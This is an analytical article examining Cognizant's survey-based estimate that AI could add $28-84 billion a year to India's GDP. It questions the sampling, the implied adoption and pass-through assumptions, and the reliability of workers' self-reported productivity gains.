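# Cognizant's estimate that AI could add up to $84 billion a year to India's GDP

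## What Cognizant reported and whom it asked

In early November 2026 the technology services company Cognizant estimated that artificial intelligence (AI) could add $28 billion to $84 billion a year to India's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. The estimate accompanied a survey of people working for companies in India. Of the employees, 97% said that AI had made them more productive, and they reported an average gain of 15%. Of the executives, however, 84% had not seen AI reduce costs, and 91% reported no effect on revenue.

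Cognizant, based in Teaneck, New Jersey, sells consulting and outsourcing to large companies in finance, healthcare, media and consumer goods. Morningstar's investor profile *Cognizant Technology Solutions Corp* lists nearly 350,000 employees, roughly 70% of them (about 240,000) in India. Cognizant (2026) reported revenue of about $5.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company also sells AI services and AI training, so it has a stake in how Indian businesses interpret the estimate.

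Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If an insurance office used to settle 100 claims a day and now settles 115 with the same staff and hours, its labour productivity has risen by 15%. Cognizant's 15% is self-reported, meaning that workers estimated how much more productive AI has made them. Their measured output might have risen by more, by less or not at all.

Public information about the study comes from press coverage. Cognizant's own report or press release on the India figures, if it issued one, is hard to find. The fullest description is by Padmini Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India's GDP*, which The New Indian Express published on 3 November. Two days later, the Hindi daily Amar Ujala published *जीडीपी को 84 अरब डॉलर तक बढ़ा सकता है एआई* (2026), which gave the same dollar range and the same 97% and 15% figures, and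 attributed the study to Cognizant India, the company's Indian arm. Both newspapers were presumably working from what Cognizant gave them, so their agreement confirms only what the company said.

### The survey and its results

Cognizant used answers from 700 enterprise employees and 75 senior executives in 10 industries. The table lists the main results as Dhruvaraj reports them.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Result |
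|---|---|---|
| Addition to GDP under "realistic adoption scenarios" (the adoption range) | Cognizant's calculation | $28 billion to $84 billion a year |
| Addition to GDP if the whole workforce adopts AI and every gain becomes output (the ceiling) | Cognizant's calculation, which the company says is not a forecast | $830 billion a year |
| Employees reporting a productivity gain from AI | Employees | 97% |
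| Average size of the reported gain | Employees | 15% |
| Employees who have completed AI training | Employees | 74% (56% globally) |
| Employees with access to AI tools | Executives' estimate | 36% |
| Executives reporting better workforce productivity | Executives | 35% |
| Executives who have not seen AI reduce costs | Executives | 84% |
| Executives reporting no impact on revenue | Executives | 91% |
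| Executives who have paused or stopped AI initiatives because the return was unclear | Executives | 37% |

As the middle column shows, the figures on productivity gains and training come from employees describing themselves, while the figure on access (the share of employees whose employer gives them AI tools) comes from executives estimating for their companies. The 74% for training and the 36% for access therefore describe different groups of people, and an executive's guess about a large workforce can easily be inaccurate. Indian companies may have trained twice as many people as they have given AI tools, but these two percentages are not enough to show it.

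The executives' answers also come from a small group. Of 75 people, 37% is about 28, and the 35% who saw better workforce productivity are about 26. Even if Cognizant had picked its executives at random from all the business leaders it wanted to describe, the margin of error on those two figures would be roughly 11 percentage points either way. On the 91% it would be between 6 and 7 points, too small to change the finding that most executives saw no effect on revenue. With 700 employees, the margin on the 97% would be about one point, but even a larger sample would not show whether those employees resemble other Indian workers.

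Neither newspaper reports who carried out the survey, when, or how respondents were recruited. Cognizant has given such details for other surveys that covered India in the same year. For Cognizant's *37% of Entry Level Tasks in India Already Done by AI* (2026), a study with the education company Pearson, the polling firm Wakefield Research questioned 750 human resources professionals in the United States, Britain and India between 23 March and 3 April. All were directors or above at companies with at least 1,000 employees. For Cognizant's *Only 12% of Indian Enterprises Have a Fully Consolidated View* (2026), on technology spending, the research firm Dun & Bradstreet surveyed 105 senior leaders online. A similar method note may well exist for the GDP study, but without one, a reader cannot tell whether the 700 employees were a cross-section of their companies' staff or mainly people who already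 used AI.

The results by industry are harder to interpret. Dhruvaraj puts healthcare first, with 38% of employees reporting productivity gains, followed by communications at 31% and banking and technology at 28% each. The figure for retail and consumer packaged goods is 18%. These are most probably the shares of employees who reported a large gain, perhaps of more than 20%. They cannot be the shares who reported any gain, since 97% of the whole sample did, and they are unlikely to be average gains, since all five exceed the overall average of 15%. Cognizant used the 20% threshold for manufacturing, where 82% of employees reported some improvement and 27% expected gains of more than 20%. The word "expected" suggests that at least one of the industry figures mixes what workers have experienced with what they hope for.

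### The link to Cognizant's global survey

Earlier in 2026, Cognizant published several reports from a survey of 1,100 senior business leaders and 4,400 employees. The respondents worked at 100 startups and at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. *No skills, no payoff* (2026) dealt mainly with the employees and their training, and *Closing the AI execution gap* (2026) dealt mainly with the leaders and their returns.

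The Indian respondents are probably part of this global sample. Both surveys covered 10 industries and asked executives about worker productivity, costs, revenue and discontinued projects. The India coverage also compares the 74% of Indian employees with AI training to 56% "globally", which implies that Cognizant asked employees elsewhere the same question. But neither global report breaks its sample down by country, and neither newspaper says where the 700 and the 75 came from, so Cognizant could have run a separate Indian survey with the same questionnaire.

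If the inference is right, most of the Indian respondents would work for very large employers, some presumably in the Indian offices of foreign multinationals. More than 90% of those surveyed globally were at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, and the average revenue was about $7.6 billion. In the global results, Cognizant wrote that 90% of workers felt they had seen at least some boost, which it defined as an increase of more than 5%. If the Indian figure of 97% follows the same definition, it leaves out anyone who thought AI had made them faster by 5% or less.

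Indian employees were a little more positive than employees worldwide, at 97% against 90%, but Indian executives were more negative than executives worldwide. According to Cognizant, just over half of the leaders in the global survey had noticed an improvement in worker productivity, against 35% in India, and about a quarter had paused or discontinued AI deployments, against 37% in India. With 75 executives, the difference in paused or discontinued deployments is close to what chance could produce, but the difference in worker productivity is larger than that. The gap between what employees and executives report therefore appears to be wider in India than elsewhere, at least among the people Cognizant asked.

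Cognizant notes in its report on the global leaders that the outcome measures "reflect perception of improvement rather than independently verified figures". The same caution applies to the Indian answers, whether or not they come from the same survey.

### Cognizant's interest in the result

According to Dhruvaraj, Cognizant said that turning productivity improvements into economic gains would take wider access to AI tools, continued employee training and better measurement of business outcomes. Rajesh Varrier, who chairs Cognizant India, said much the same and added that India would need "an enabling environment for responsible AI at scale".

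Cognizant sells help with each of these. On access, Cognizant (2026) announced on 10 November, a week after the study appeared, that it was dedicating more than 25,000 staff to installing and running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its clients. Rediff's *Cognizant Launches New AI Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026) describes a new managed service in which Cognizant operates the Claude-based systems for the client. On training, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that about 315,000 Cognizant staff use the company's learning platform, SkillSpring, which it now also offers to clients. Cognizant also trains heavily for its own needs, and the first phase of its new learning centre in Chennai covers 165,000 square feet, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Boosts AI Talent With New Chennai Learning Center* (2026).

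Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar, told investors in October that clients increasingly want to turn AI spending into "measurable business outcomes", and that the company sees room to charge by outcome. He said Cognizant had more than 8,500 AI projects for clients, and called AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the biggest opportunity in business technology since digitisation.

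Cognizant's other research has tended to support hiring firms like itself. In March 2026 it published a study of 600 people who make decisions about AI. Rediff's *Cognizant Research* (2026) led with the finding that companies prefer to hire "AI-builder" firms, which is Cognizant's label for itself. Cognizant's report on the global leaders found that 72% to 76% of companies with a focused investment strategy, including the group with the best results, worked with an external partner, against 54% to 60% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that partners improve results, because companies with money and ambition might both do well with AI and hire consultants.

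Cognizant also regularly publishes large dollar estimates. Cognizant (2024) estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could add $477 billion to $1 trillion a year to US GDP, depending, as in the Indian estimate, on how many businesses adopt it. Cognizant published *AI Can Unlock $4.5 Trillion in U.S. Labor Productivity Today* (2026) in January 2026. In June, Cognizant (2026) put the unrealised annual value of AI across the Global 2000 at $4.7 trillion. These totals measure different things and should not be ranked against each other, but each suggests to prospective clients that they could gain a great deal of money from AI.

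However, Cognizant has published results that a company only advertising AI would have left out. It reported that 91% of the Indian executives saw no effect on revenue and that more than a third had halted projects. In its global research, two-thirds of leaders could not show measurable gains in business productivity. Cognizant also stated that the $830 billion ceiling is not a forecast, although it could have let headlines use that larger number.

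However, poor results can also serve Cognizant's interest. The firm sells the installation of AI, so it benefits when the tools work but customers have not yet profited from them. When Kumar presented the global findings in June, he said that the two-thirds of organisations without business gains had an "execution gap", and that "Cognizant exists precisely to close it." The Indian results fit the same pitch, because workers say they are more productive but employers cannot find the financial gains.

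The survey answers are the respondents' own, and the executives' complaints are credible partly because they reflect badly on the product. Cognizant's interest matters more where the company had to make its own judgement, above all in deciding which level of adoption counts as "realistic". The $830 billion ceiling is based on the whole workforce adopting AI and every gain becoming output. The press reports do not include the assumptions Cognizant made on either point to arrive at $28 billion or $84 billion.

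## How a productivity gain is turned into a GDP figure

An estimate like Cognizant's usually starts from the size of an economy and multiplies it by three fractions:

added GDP = economic base × average gain × adoption × pass-through

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year and AI makes the people who use it 10% more productive. If everyone uses AI and all of the gain becomes output, the economy grows by $100. If only half the workforce uses it and only half of their gain becomes output, the economy grows by $25. Because these factors are multiplied together, an estimate that is 20% too high for any one of them makes the result 20% too high.

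The formula is a reconstruction, since the press coverage gives only Cognizant's results. But it fits Dhruvaraj's report, in which Cognizant said the economic gains would depend on how widely businesses adopt AI and whether employees' productivity improvements become measurable output. Those conditions are the formula's last two factors, and the $830 billion ceiling is the result when both are 100%. Each factor is an assumption that could be wrong.

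| Factor | The premise | Value for India |
|---|---|---|
| Economic base | AI can raise output in all the activity included in this sum | Not reported |
| Average gain | Workers who use AI produce this much more | 15%, from employees' own answers |
| Adoption | Workers responsible for this share of the base use AI in their work | 100% for the ceiling, not reported for the adoption range |
| Pass-through | This fraction of the workers' gains ends up as additional economic output | 100% for the ceiling, not reported for the adoption range |

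The adoption rate has to reflect how much adopters produce as well as how many there are. If 10% of workers use AI and each produces twice the national average, they account for 20% of output. A simple headcount would then understate the effect of their gains, and would overstate the effect if adopters produced less than average.

### What the adoption range implies

The low end of Cognizant's range, $28 billion, is 3.4% of the ceiling, and the high end, $84 billion, is 10.1%. If the ceiling and the range use the same base and average gain, each percentage must equal adoption multiplied by pass-through. Neither factor can be calculated without assuming a value for the other.

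| If this share of the workforce adopts AI | Pass-through needed for $28 billion | Pass-through needed for $84 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 101% |
| 20% | 17% | 51% |
| 36% | 9% | 28% |
| 60% | 6% | 17% |
| 100% | 3% | 10% |

The 36% row generously treats the executives' estimate of access to AI tools as the adoption rate for the whole Indian workforce. On that assumption, Cognizant's estimate would imply that between 9% and 28% of workers' gains become additional output. The 10% row contains an impossible value, because pass-through cannot exceed 100%. To reach $84 billion, workers who produce at least a tenth of the base would have to adopt AI, even if all of their gain became additional output.

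The high end is exactly three times the low end. Since Cognizant calls these "adoption scenarios", it may have held pass-through constant and tripled adoption. With pass-through fixed at one third, for example, adoption of 10% and 30% would give about $28 billion and $83 billion. *New work, new world with generative AI*, Cognizant's earlier report on the United States, used a model with low, middle and high levels of business adoption, built with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. But adoption fixed at 36%, with pass-through rising from 9% to 28%, fits the Indian range just as well. If the range reflects adoption, India's main task would be to get AI to more workers. If it reflects pass-through, the task would be to get more out of the workers who already have it.

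### The base behind the $830 billion ceiling

If adoption and pass-through are both 100%, the ceiling should equal the base multiplied by the average gain. Dividing $830 billion by 15% gives a base of about $5.5 trillion. That is a third larger than the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) April 2026 estimate of India's GDP, which was $4.15 trillion according to Upstox's *India no longer 4th largest economy, drops to 6th place* (2026). It is also 22% larger than the $4.52 trillion that the IMF forecast in October for 2027, as reported in The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026).

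Rounding cannot explain the difference. If the 15% average gain was rounded from anywhere between 14.5% and 15.5%, the base would still be between $5.4 trillion and $5.7 trillion.

Cognizant may have used India's expected GDP in a later year. *Recent International Monetary Fund Projections of India's GDP Growth*, from the exam-coaching site Shankar IAS Parliament, gives the IMF's April projections as $5.06 trillion for 2028 and $6.79 trillion for 2031. With steady growth between those years, India's GDP would pass $5.5 trillion in about 2029. Under an older forecast, it would do so sooner. In October 2025 the IMF expected India's GDP to reach $4.96 trillion in 2027, but by April 2026 it had cut that figure to $4.58 trillion, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Ten Optical Illusions of India's GDP Ranking by the IMF*. However, neither newspaper mentions a target year, and "could add" $830 billion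 "annually" reads more like a statement about the present economy.

Cognizant's global research gives a clue to how it handles the base. *New frontiers, new frictions*, which draws on a survey of more than 10,000 workers, states that a uniform 5% rise in labour productivity worldwide could add roughly $6 trillion to GDP, which implies a base of $120 trillion. According to Trading Economics, India's 2024 GDP of $3.9 trillion was 3.69% of the world economy, which was therefore about $106 trillion. Two years of 6% growth in dollar terms would bring it to about $119 trillion. Cognizant therefore seems to have taken 5% of everything the world produces, with no reduction for adoption or pass-through.

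In 2024, Cognizant similarly paired a US productivity increase of 1.7% to 3.5% with its estimate of $477 billion to $1 trillion. Dividing the dollars by the percentages gives $28 trillion to $29 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy at the time. In that model, though, Cognizant and Oxford Economics had already allowed for adoption in the percentages.

Cognizant introduced the 5% in the global calculation as an illustration; it did not come from the survey either. Yet the subtitle of the research describes the $6 trillion as "trapped productivity", which suggests that the company found it in the workforce.

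If Cognizant had multiplied India's whole GDP ($4.15 trillion, by the IMF's April figure) by 15% in the same way, it would have got about $623 billion, more than $200 billion short of the ceiling. A 20% gain would fit much better, giving $830 billion. In the global survey, Cognizant asked workers to compare their current gain with the gain they would expect with the best tools and resources. Many reported a current gain of 0% to 10%, while far more expected 10% to 20% or above with that support. Cognizant may have asked its Indian respondents the same question and based the ceiling on their answers. If so, the ceiling would rest on the gain workers hope for, not on the 15% in the headlines.

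That is only a guess, and the match could be a coincidence. Cognizant might also have used a different gain for each industry and added up the results. Because of the mismatch, it is unclear whether the company used a larger economy than India's or a larger gain than the one it publicised. The answer also affects the adoption range. If Cognizant had used $4.15 trillion and 15%, with the same 3.4% and 10.1% for adoption and pass-through combined, the range would be $21 billion to $63 billion.

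The dollar GDP figure used as a base also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The IMF converts India's GDP from rupees at the average market exchange rate, so when the rupee falls, India's GDP in dollars can shrink while its real output grows. India's new GDP series also lowered the total in rupees by 3.2%, according to BasisPoint Insight. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the IMF's forecast of India's 2027 GDP fell by 9%, from $4.96 trillion to $4.52 trillion. Any estimate calculated as a fixed percentage of that forecast would also have fallen by 9%.

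### A one-time rise or faster growth

The adoption range is 0.7% to 2.0% of India's GDP if GDP is taken as $4.15 trillion, and 0.6% to 1.9% of the IMF's forecast for 2027. India's GDP rose from $3.76 trillion in 2024 to $3.96 trillion in 2025, an increase of about $195 billion, according to World Bank data in *Gross Domestic Product for India*, a series in the US Federal Reserve database FRED. At that pace, the economy adds $28 billion in less than two months and $84 billion in a little over five.

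Cognizant's word "annually" most naturally describes a level effect, a one-time rise in yearly output that then persists. For example, if AI raises India's output by 2% and has no further effect, GDP stays 2% higher than it would have been without AI. If the tools took five years to spread, growth would be about 0.4 percentage points a year higher during those years and then return to its earlier pace.

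A growth effect of the same size would raise output far more over time. The IMF expects India's economy to grow by 7% in 2026, according to The Express Tribune. If AI raised that to 9% and kept it there, output after ten years would be about 20% higher than on the old path, compared with 2% higher with a level effect. The formula does not support such a claim. It multiplies today's economy by a gain that workers have already reported, and workers who become 15% more productive once do not become 15% more productive again every year. AI could keep improving and bring new gains, but estimating them would require evidence about future improvements, which a survey of present users cannot provide.

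Another mistake is to add up the annual gains and treat the total as a rise in annual GDP. If AI added $84 billion a year for five years, India would produce $420 billion more in total than it would have without AI, but its GDP in the fifth year would be only $84 billion higher.

### How economists make the same conversion

Economists use two main methods to get from gains at work to a figure for a whole economy. In one, researchers ask workers how many hours AI has saved them and average the answers over the whole workforce, counting people who don't use AI as zero. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used this method to estimate aggregate productivity from US workers' reported time savings.

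*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) shows how much the average time saving depends on which workers are counted. Working time fell by an average of 3.8% among workers who had used generative AI in the week before the survey, but by 1.4% across the whole workforce, which implies that about 37% of the workforce were users. The effect also varied widely among users: about half saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few spent longer on their work than before.

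If people do the same work in 1.4% less time, output per hour rises by about 1.4%. The two percentages differ more for larger savings. For example, a 15% rise in productivity means doing the same work in 13% less time. Cognizant's average is therefore more than three times the saving among users in that study, before allowing for Indian employees who have no AI tools.

Higher output per hour raises GDP only if someone uses the saved time to produce something that a customer values. If an accountant finishes the monthly accounts two hours early and goes home, her productivity has risen but the economy produces the same amount as before. As an illustration, a 1.4% gain across the workforce would be worth about $58 billion a year in an economy of $4.15 trillion, which is near the middle of Cognizant's range. This assumes that Indian workers use AI as widely as the workers in the study and put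 all the time they save into work of average value.

The second method starts from the tasks that people do in each job. An economist lists them, judges which ones AI can do or speed up, and estimates how much cheaper those tasks become. The gain for the economy is roughly the share of all tasks that AI affects, weighted by their value, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this calculation in 2024.

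Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI could help with tasks that make up 20% of an economy's costs, and businesses find it worthwhile for a quarter of those tasks. AI then affects 5% of the economy. If it makes those tasks 15% cheaper, the overall gain is 5% × 15%, or 0.75%. For India, that would be about $31 billion a year, close to the bottom of Cognizant's range, even though workers who use AI for those tasks might truthfully report large improvements. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, justifies the multiplication. If an economy already uses its resources efficiently, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the improvement times the activity's weight in the economy.

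The task method holds the list of tasks fixed, so it leaves out new products, new kinds of work and discoveries that AI might make possible. Its inputs also go out of date. Judgements made in 2024 about which tasks AI could perform were based on much weaker systems than those now on sale. With current systems, both the share of tasks AI can perform and the saving on each could be considerably larger. The survey method avoids this problem because workers describe the tools they have now, but it depends on workers being able to judge how much those tools have helped them.

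Cognizant has used the task method for the US. Its model of the US economy with Oxford Economics covered 18,000 tasks across 1,000 jobs. In 2024, it predicted that businesses' adoption of generative AI could rise from 13% to 31% in four to eight years. It also based its January 2026 estimate of $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity on tasks. That figure is more than four times the top of its 2024 range for the US. It is more like the Indian ceiling than the Indian adoption range because it describes potential. Cognizant says businesses would have to reorganise how they work and keep retraining their staff to obtain it. For India, the company appears to have started instead from what employees said about themselves.

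### Why workers' gains cannot be multiplied by all of GDP

GDP is, by definition, the number of workers multiplied by their average output. If output per worker rises by 5% everywhere and the number of workers stays the same, GDP rises by 5%. Cognizant's statement about the world economy is correct in that sense. But an employee who feels 15% more productive is describing her own tasks, and output per worker across a country also depends on many other things.

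Some of a country's output depends on equipment, buildings and land. A bottling plant whose planners and clerks work 15% faster does not fill 15% more bottles if its machines already run at full speed. In a common textbook model, output depends on capital and labour, and a gain in labour's effectiveness raises output roughly in proportion to labour's share of income. If that share is one half, making every worker 15% more effective raises output by 1.15 to the power of 0.5, minus 1, or about 7%. On India's $4.15 trillion GDP, that is about $300 billion, roughly half of what multiplying GDP by 15% gives. Over time companies would probably buy more machines, and output could eventually rise by the full 15%, but the companies would have to pay for the machines first.

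Labour's share also varies between industries. In its *AIdea report 2025* (2025), the consulting firm EY expects generative AI to raise productivity most in India's services, because labour accounts for a larger share of gross output there, and less in manufacturing and construction. EY calculates that the technology could save corporate workers 8 to 10 hours a week, at least a fifth of a 40-hour week, but it estimates the resulting productivity gain at only 2.61% by 2030.

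The people Cognizant surveyed work for enterprises in 10 industries, but India's GDP also includes the output of farmers, street traders, builders and domestic workers, as well as rent from property. Applying the 15% to all of GDP assumes that AI would help a rice farmer as much as it would help a bank analyst.

Applying the gain to fewer industries changes the result considerably. Finance, information technology and professional services produce about 23% of India's gross value added, a measure close to GDP that leaves out taxes and subsidies on products. Prokerala's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026) takes that figure from the research firm Equirus Economics, which considers these the industries most exposed to AI. They account for about $950 billion of a $4.15 trillion economy. If every worker in them became 15% more productive and the whole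 gain showed up in output, it would be worth about $143 billion a year, around 1.7 times Cognizant's upper estimate of $84 billion.

If 36% of that activity adopted AI, it could add at most about $52 billion. Reaching Cognizant's $28 billion would then require a little over half of the workers' gains to become output, and its $84 billion would be out of reach. AI is also useful outside those three industries, since Cognizant's respondents in healthcare, retail and manufacturing reported gains too. Adoption in finance and technology may well be above 36%. But to reach $84 billion with a 15% gain, either AI would have to raise output well beyond the most exposed industries, or most people in those industries would have to use it and turn most of their gain into output.

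## What a self-reported gain of 15% shows

Cognizant published a value for only one factor in the formula, the average gain of 15%, which comes from employees' own answers. An employee who says that AI has made her more productive might mean that her work feels faster, that a task takes her less time, that she produces more, or that her output is worth more, and she could give a different number for each.

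Suppose a bank employee spends 20 hours of her 40-hour week writing 20 summaries of loan applications, at an hour each. She spends the other 20 hours on calls and meetings about those applications, where she doesn't use AI. Her bank then buys an AI tool that drafts each summary in seconds, and she feels that each one now takes her half an hour. It actually takes 45 minutes, because she has to check the figures and rewrite some of the text. She saves five hours a week.

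She can use those five hours to raise her weekly total from 20 applications to about 23, but only if more applications are waiting. Even then, the bank earns more only if the extra applications lead to loans it would otherwise have missed, rather than loans a colleague would have handled anyway.

| What she might have in mind | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How the task feels | Half the time |
| Actual time on the task | 25% less |
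| Actual time on the whole job | 12.5% less |
| Output per week | About 14% more if applications are waiting, otherwise no change |
| Value to the bank | More only if it makes loans it would otherwise have missed |

GDP depends on the last row, but neither newspaper gives the wording of Cognizant's question, so the 15% could refer to any of the five rows. If the gain applies to a whole 40-hour week, employees can do the same work in a little over five fewer hours, which saves about an hour each working day. If employees were thinking only of the tasks they do with AI, and those tasks took up half their week, their overall gain would be about 7%.

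METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about the value they created with AI and, separately, the speed at which they worked. According to the investment site Angels Den, the median worker reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour when it would have taken a week by hand. But if she would never have spent a week on it, the display was probably not worth a week's work to her. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so other workers' gains may be larger or smaller.

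### How many employees gained, and by how much

The 97% is the share of people who reported a gain and does not measure how much each person gained. Cognizant's global survey counted only gains above 5%, but Dhruvaraj gives no threshold for India. If Cognizant counted any gain there, the 97% would include both someone who saves five minutes in an eight-hour day, about 1%, and someone who has doubled her output.

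Figures this high are common in surveys of AI users. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 95% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that AI had made them more productive, and nearly half of the junior ones said it had cut an eight-hour task to four hours. According to the study, such answers reflect how people perceive time, and both optimism and the wish to give an acceptable answer can inflate them. An employee whose company has just trained her to use AI may not want to say that the tools haven't helped, particularly if she is unsure who will read her answer.

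The 15% average also depends on how Cognizant turned answers into numbers. In its separate survey of more than 10,000 workers, Cognizant sorted gains into three bands: 0% to 10%, 10% to 20%, and more than 20%. If it used bands in India too, it had to choose a value for each, and the top band has no upper limit. According to Cognizant, 17% of the 4,400 employees in the global survey put their gain above 20%. Assigning those employees a gain of 40% instead of 25% would raise the survey's average by about 2.5 percentage points.

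In manufacturing, 82% of employees reported some improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% who reported a gain across all industries. Of the 700 employees in total, about 21 did not report a gain. If Cognizant divided them evenly among its 10 industries, about 13 of those 21 were among the 70 in manufacturing, which leaves only eight among the 630 in the other nine industries. Factory work may be that different, since so much of it is physical. But Cognizant may also have used a stricter threshold for manufacturing than for the total, or questioned more people there than in other industries.

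### Why the industries cannot be ranked

The industry figures, which range from 38% in healthcare to 18% in retail, are consistent with the 15% average if they are the shares of employees who gained more than 20%. The six figures, including manufacturing's 27%, average about 28%. If 28% of all employees gained 25% each, the rest would need to gain an average of about 11% to bring the overall average to 15%, which is believable.

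All six figures are higher than the 17% of workers in the global survey who reported gains that large. Large gains may be more common in India, but the manufacturing figure describes gains that employees "expected". If the other five do too, comparing them with the gains that workers worldwide said they had already made would be misleading.

The samples behind these figures are small, with 70 people in each industry. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For healthcare's 38%, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 49%. For communications, at 31%, the range is about 20% to 42%. The seven-point gap between the two industries amounts to five people, and its margin of error is about 16 points, so communications could easily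 have come first in another sample.

Healthcare and retail are 20 points apart. Chance would normally explain a gap of up to 14 or 15 points between two industries picked in advance, but healthcare is listed here because it came first out of ten. If the true share were 28% in all ten industries, samples of 70 would still typically produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and the lowest. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI helps workers in one Indian industry more than in another, and too weak for a company to use in deciding where to invest.

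Sampling error matters much less for the overall average. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the 15% would be less than one percentage point with 700 employees. A larger sample would shrink that margin but would not correct for employees misjudging their own gain.

### Who was in the sample

According to Dhruvaraj, the 97% reported improvements "after using AI", which suggests that almost everyone in the sample had used it. But the executives estimated that only 36% of employees had access to AI tools. If the 700 employees were a cross-section of such companies, about 250 would have tools from their employer, yet about 680 reported a gain. Either the executives' estimate is too low, or many employees use tools that their employer didn't provide, or Cognizant mainly surveyed people who already used AI.

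Employees do find their own tools. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. In the EU, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

In the same survey, 79% of the people who had used generative AI said it had made them more productive. Only they answered the question, and they were 68% of the sample, so counting non-users lowers the share who reported a gain to about 54%. Even 54% is probably too high for public sector workers in general. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they caution that its members may be more at ease with technology than other workers.

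If Cognizant left out non-users, that fits its formula, which multiplies the average gain by adoption. An average that already included non-users would count them twice. But the gain today's users report may not apply to future users. People tend to take up a tool early when it suits their work, and a nurse or a shop manager who starts using AI in 2028 may have fewer tasks that it can speed up. Better tools could offset this, but today's users can't report how much those tools will help.

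### Trained and untrained workers

Cognizant argues that training turns AI tools into productivity. Its main evidence, in the global report on skills, is a "striking" gap of 28 percentage points between trained workers (64%) and untrained workers (36%) in reporting gains of 20% or more. These percentages cannot be the shares of each group that reported such gains, though that is the natural reading. If they were, the share among all workers would be at least 36%, but the same report puts it at 17%.

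According to the caption of Cognizant's chart, the figures are the shares of people in each band of gains who were trained or untrained. Of the workers who gained 20% or more, 64% had training and 36% did not. Part of that gap exists because more workers are trained than untrained. To find how often each group reports a large gain, one has to know the size of each group. If 56% of employees worldwide had completed AI training, as Dhruvaraj's article reports, about 19% of trained workers reported a gain that large, against about 14% of untrained workers. The gap shrinks from 28 points to between five and six.

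Cognizant also changes which group its 60% figure describes when it writes about spending on AI training. According to its summary, 60% of organisations that spend more than $10 million on this training already report productivity gains. According to the body of the report, 60% of the executives who already see gains work at organisations that spend that much.

The difference is larger among workers who reported no gain, 78% of whom had no training. If they are the 10% of workers who fell short of Cognizant's 5% threshold, about 18% of untrained workers saw no real gain, compared with about 4% of trained ones. Trained workers seem to report gains more often, but this doesn't show that the training caused the gains, because trained and untrained workers differ in other ways. A company is likely to train the staff whose jobs suit AI best, and people who already like the tools are more likely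 to finish a course. Cognizant's survey of more than 10,000 workers gives direct evidence of the second effect. When their employer offered mandatory AI training, 83% of "Architects" (Cognizant's name for a group of fast adopters) completed it, compared with 53% of "Holdouts" (the slowest adopters).

Training may also change how people answer. Someone who has spent 30 hours on a course has been told repeatedly that AI saves time, and may give a higher estimate even if her output hasn't changed. A company could separate these effects by training a randomly chosen half of its staff first and comparing the output of the two halves. In Cognizant's survey, companies, managers or people's own enthusiasm had already determined who was in each group, so the survey cannot show how much more India would produce if companies trained more workers.

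### Workers' estimates against measured results

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, and most also recorded their screens.

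Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They believed their output per hour had risen by 25%, but it had fallen by about 16%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

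The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with and without AI), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. The screen recordings suggest one reason. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its work. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

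Other workers also seem to overlook the time they spend on AI's output. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) studied people who run computer systems. Participants reported finishing some full-day tasks in 15 to 30 minutes, but they also did a good deal of unseen work to make the output usable. They had begun to judge their manual work against the speed they reached with AI. A survey like Cognizant's asks people to compare their present work with what they would have done without AI, which becomes harder as they forget how long the old way took.

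The 19% slowdown in METR's trial is a poor guide to how AI affects Indian office workers in late 2026. The trial had only 16 developers, and the slowdown's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, extremely well, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer or someone writing routine letters. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025 that are far weaker than those now on sale. The developers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed is more relevant, since Cognizant asked its respondents for the same kind of estimate.

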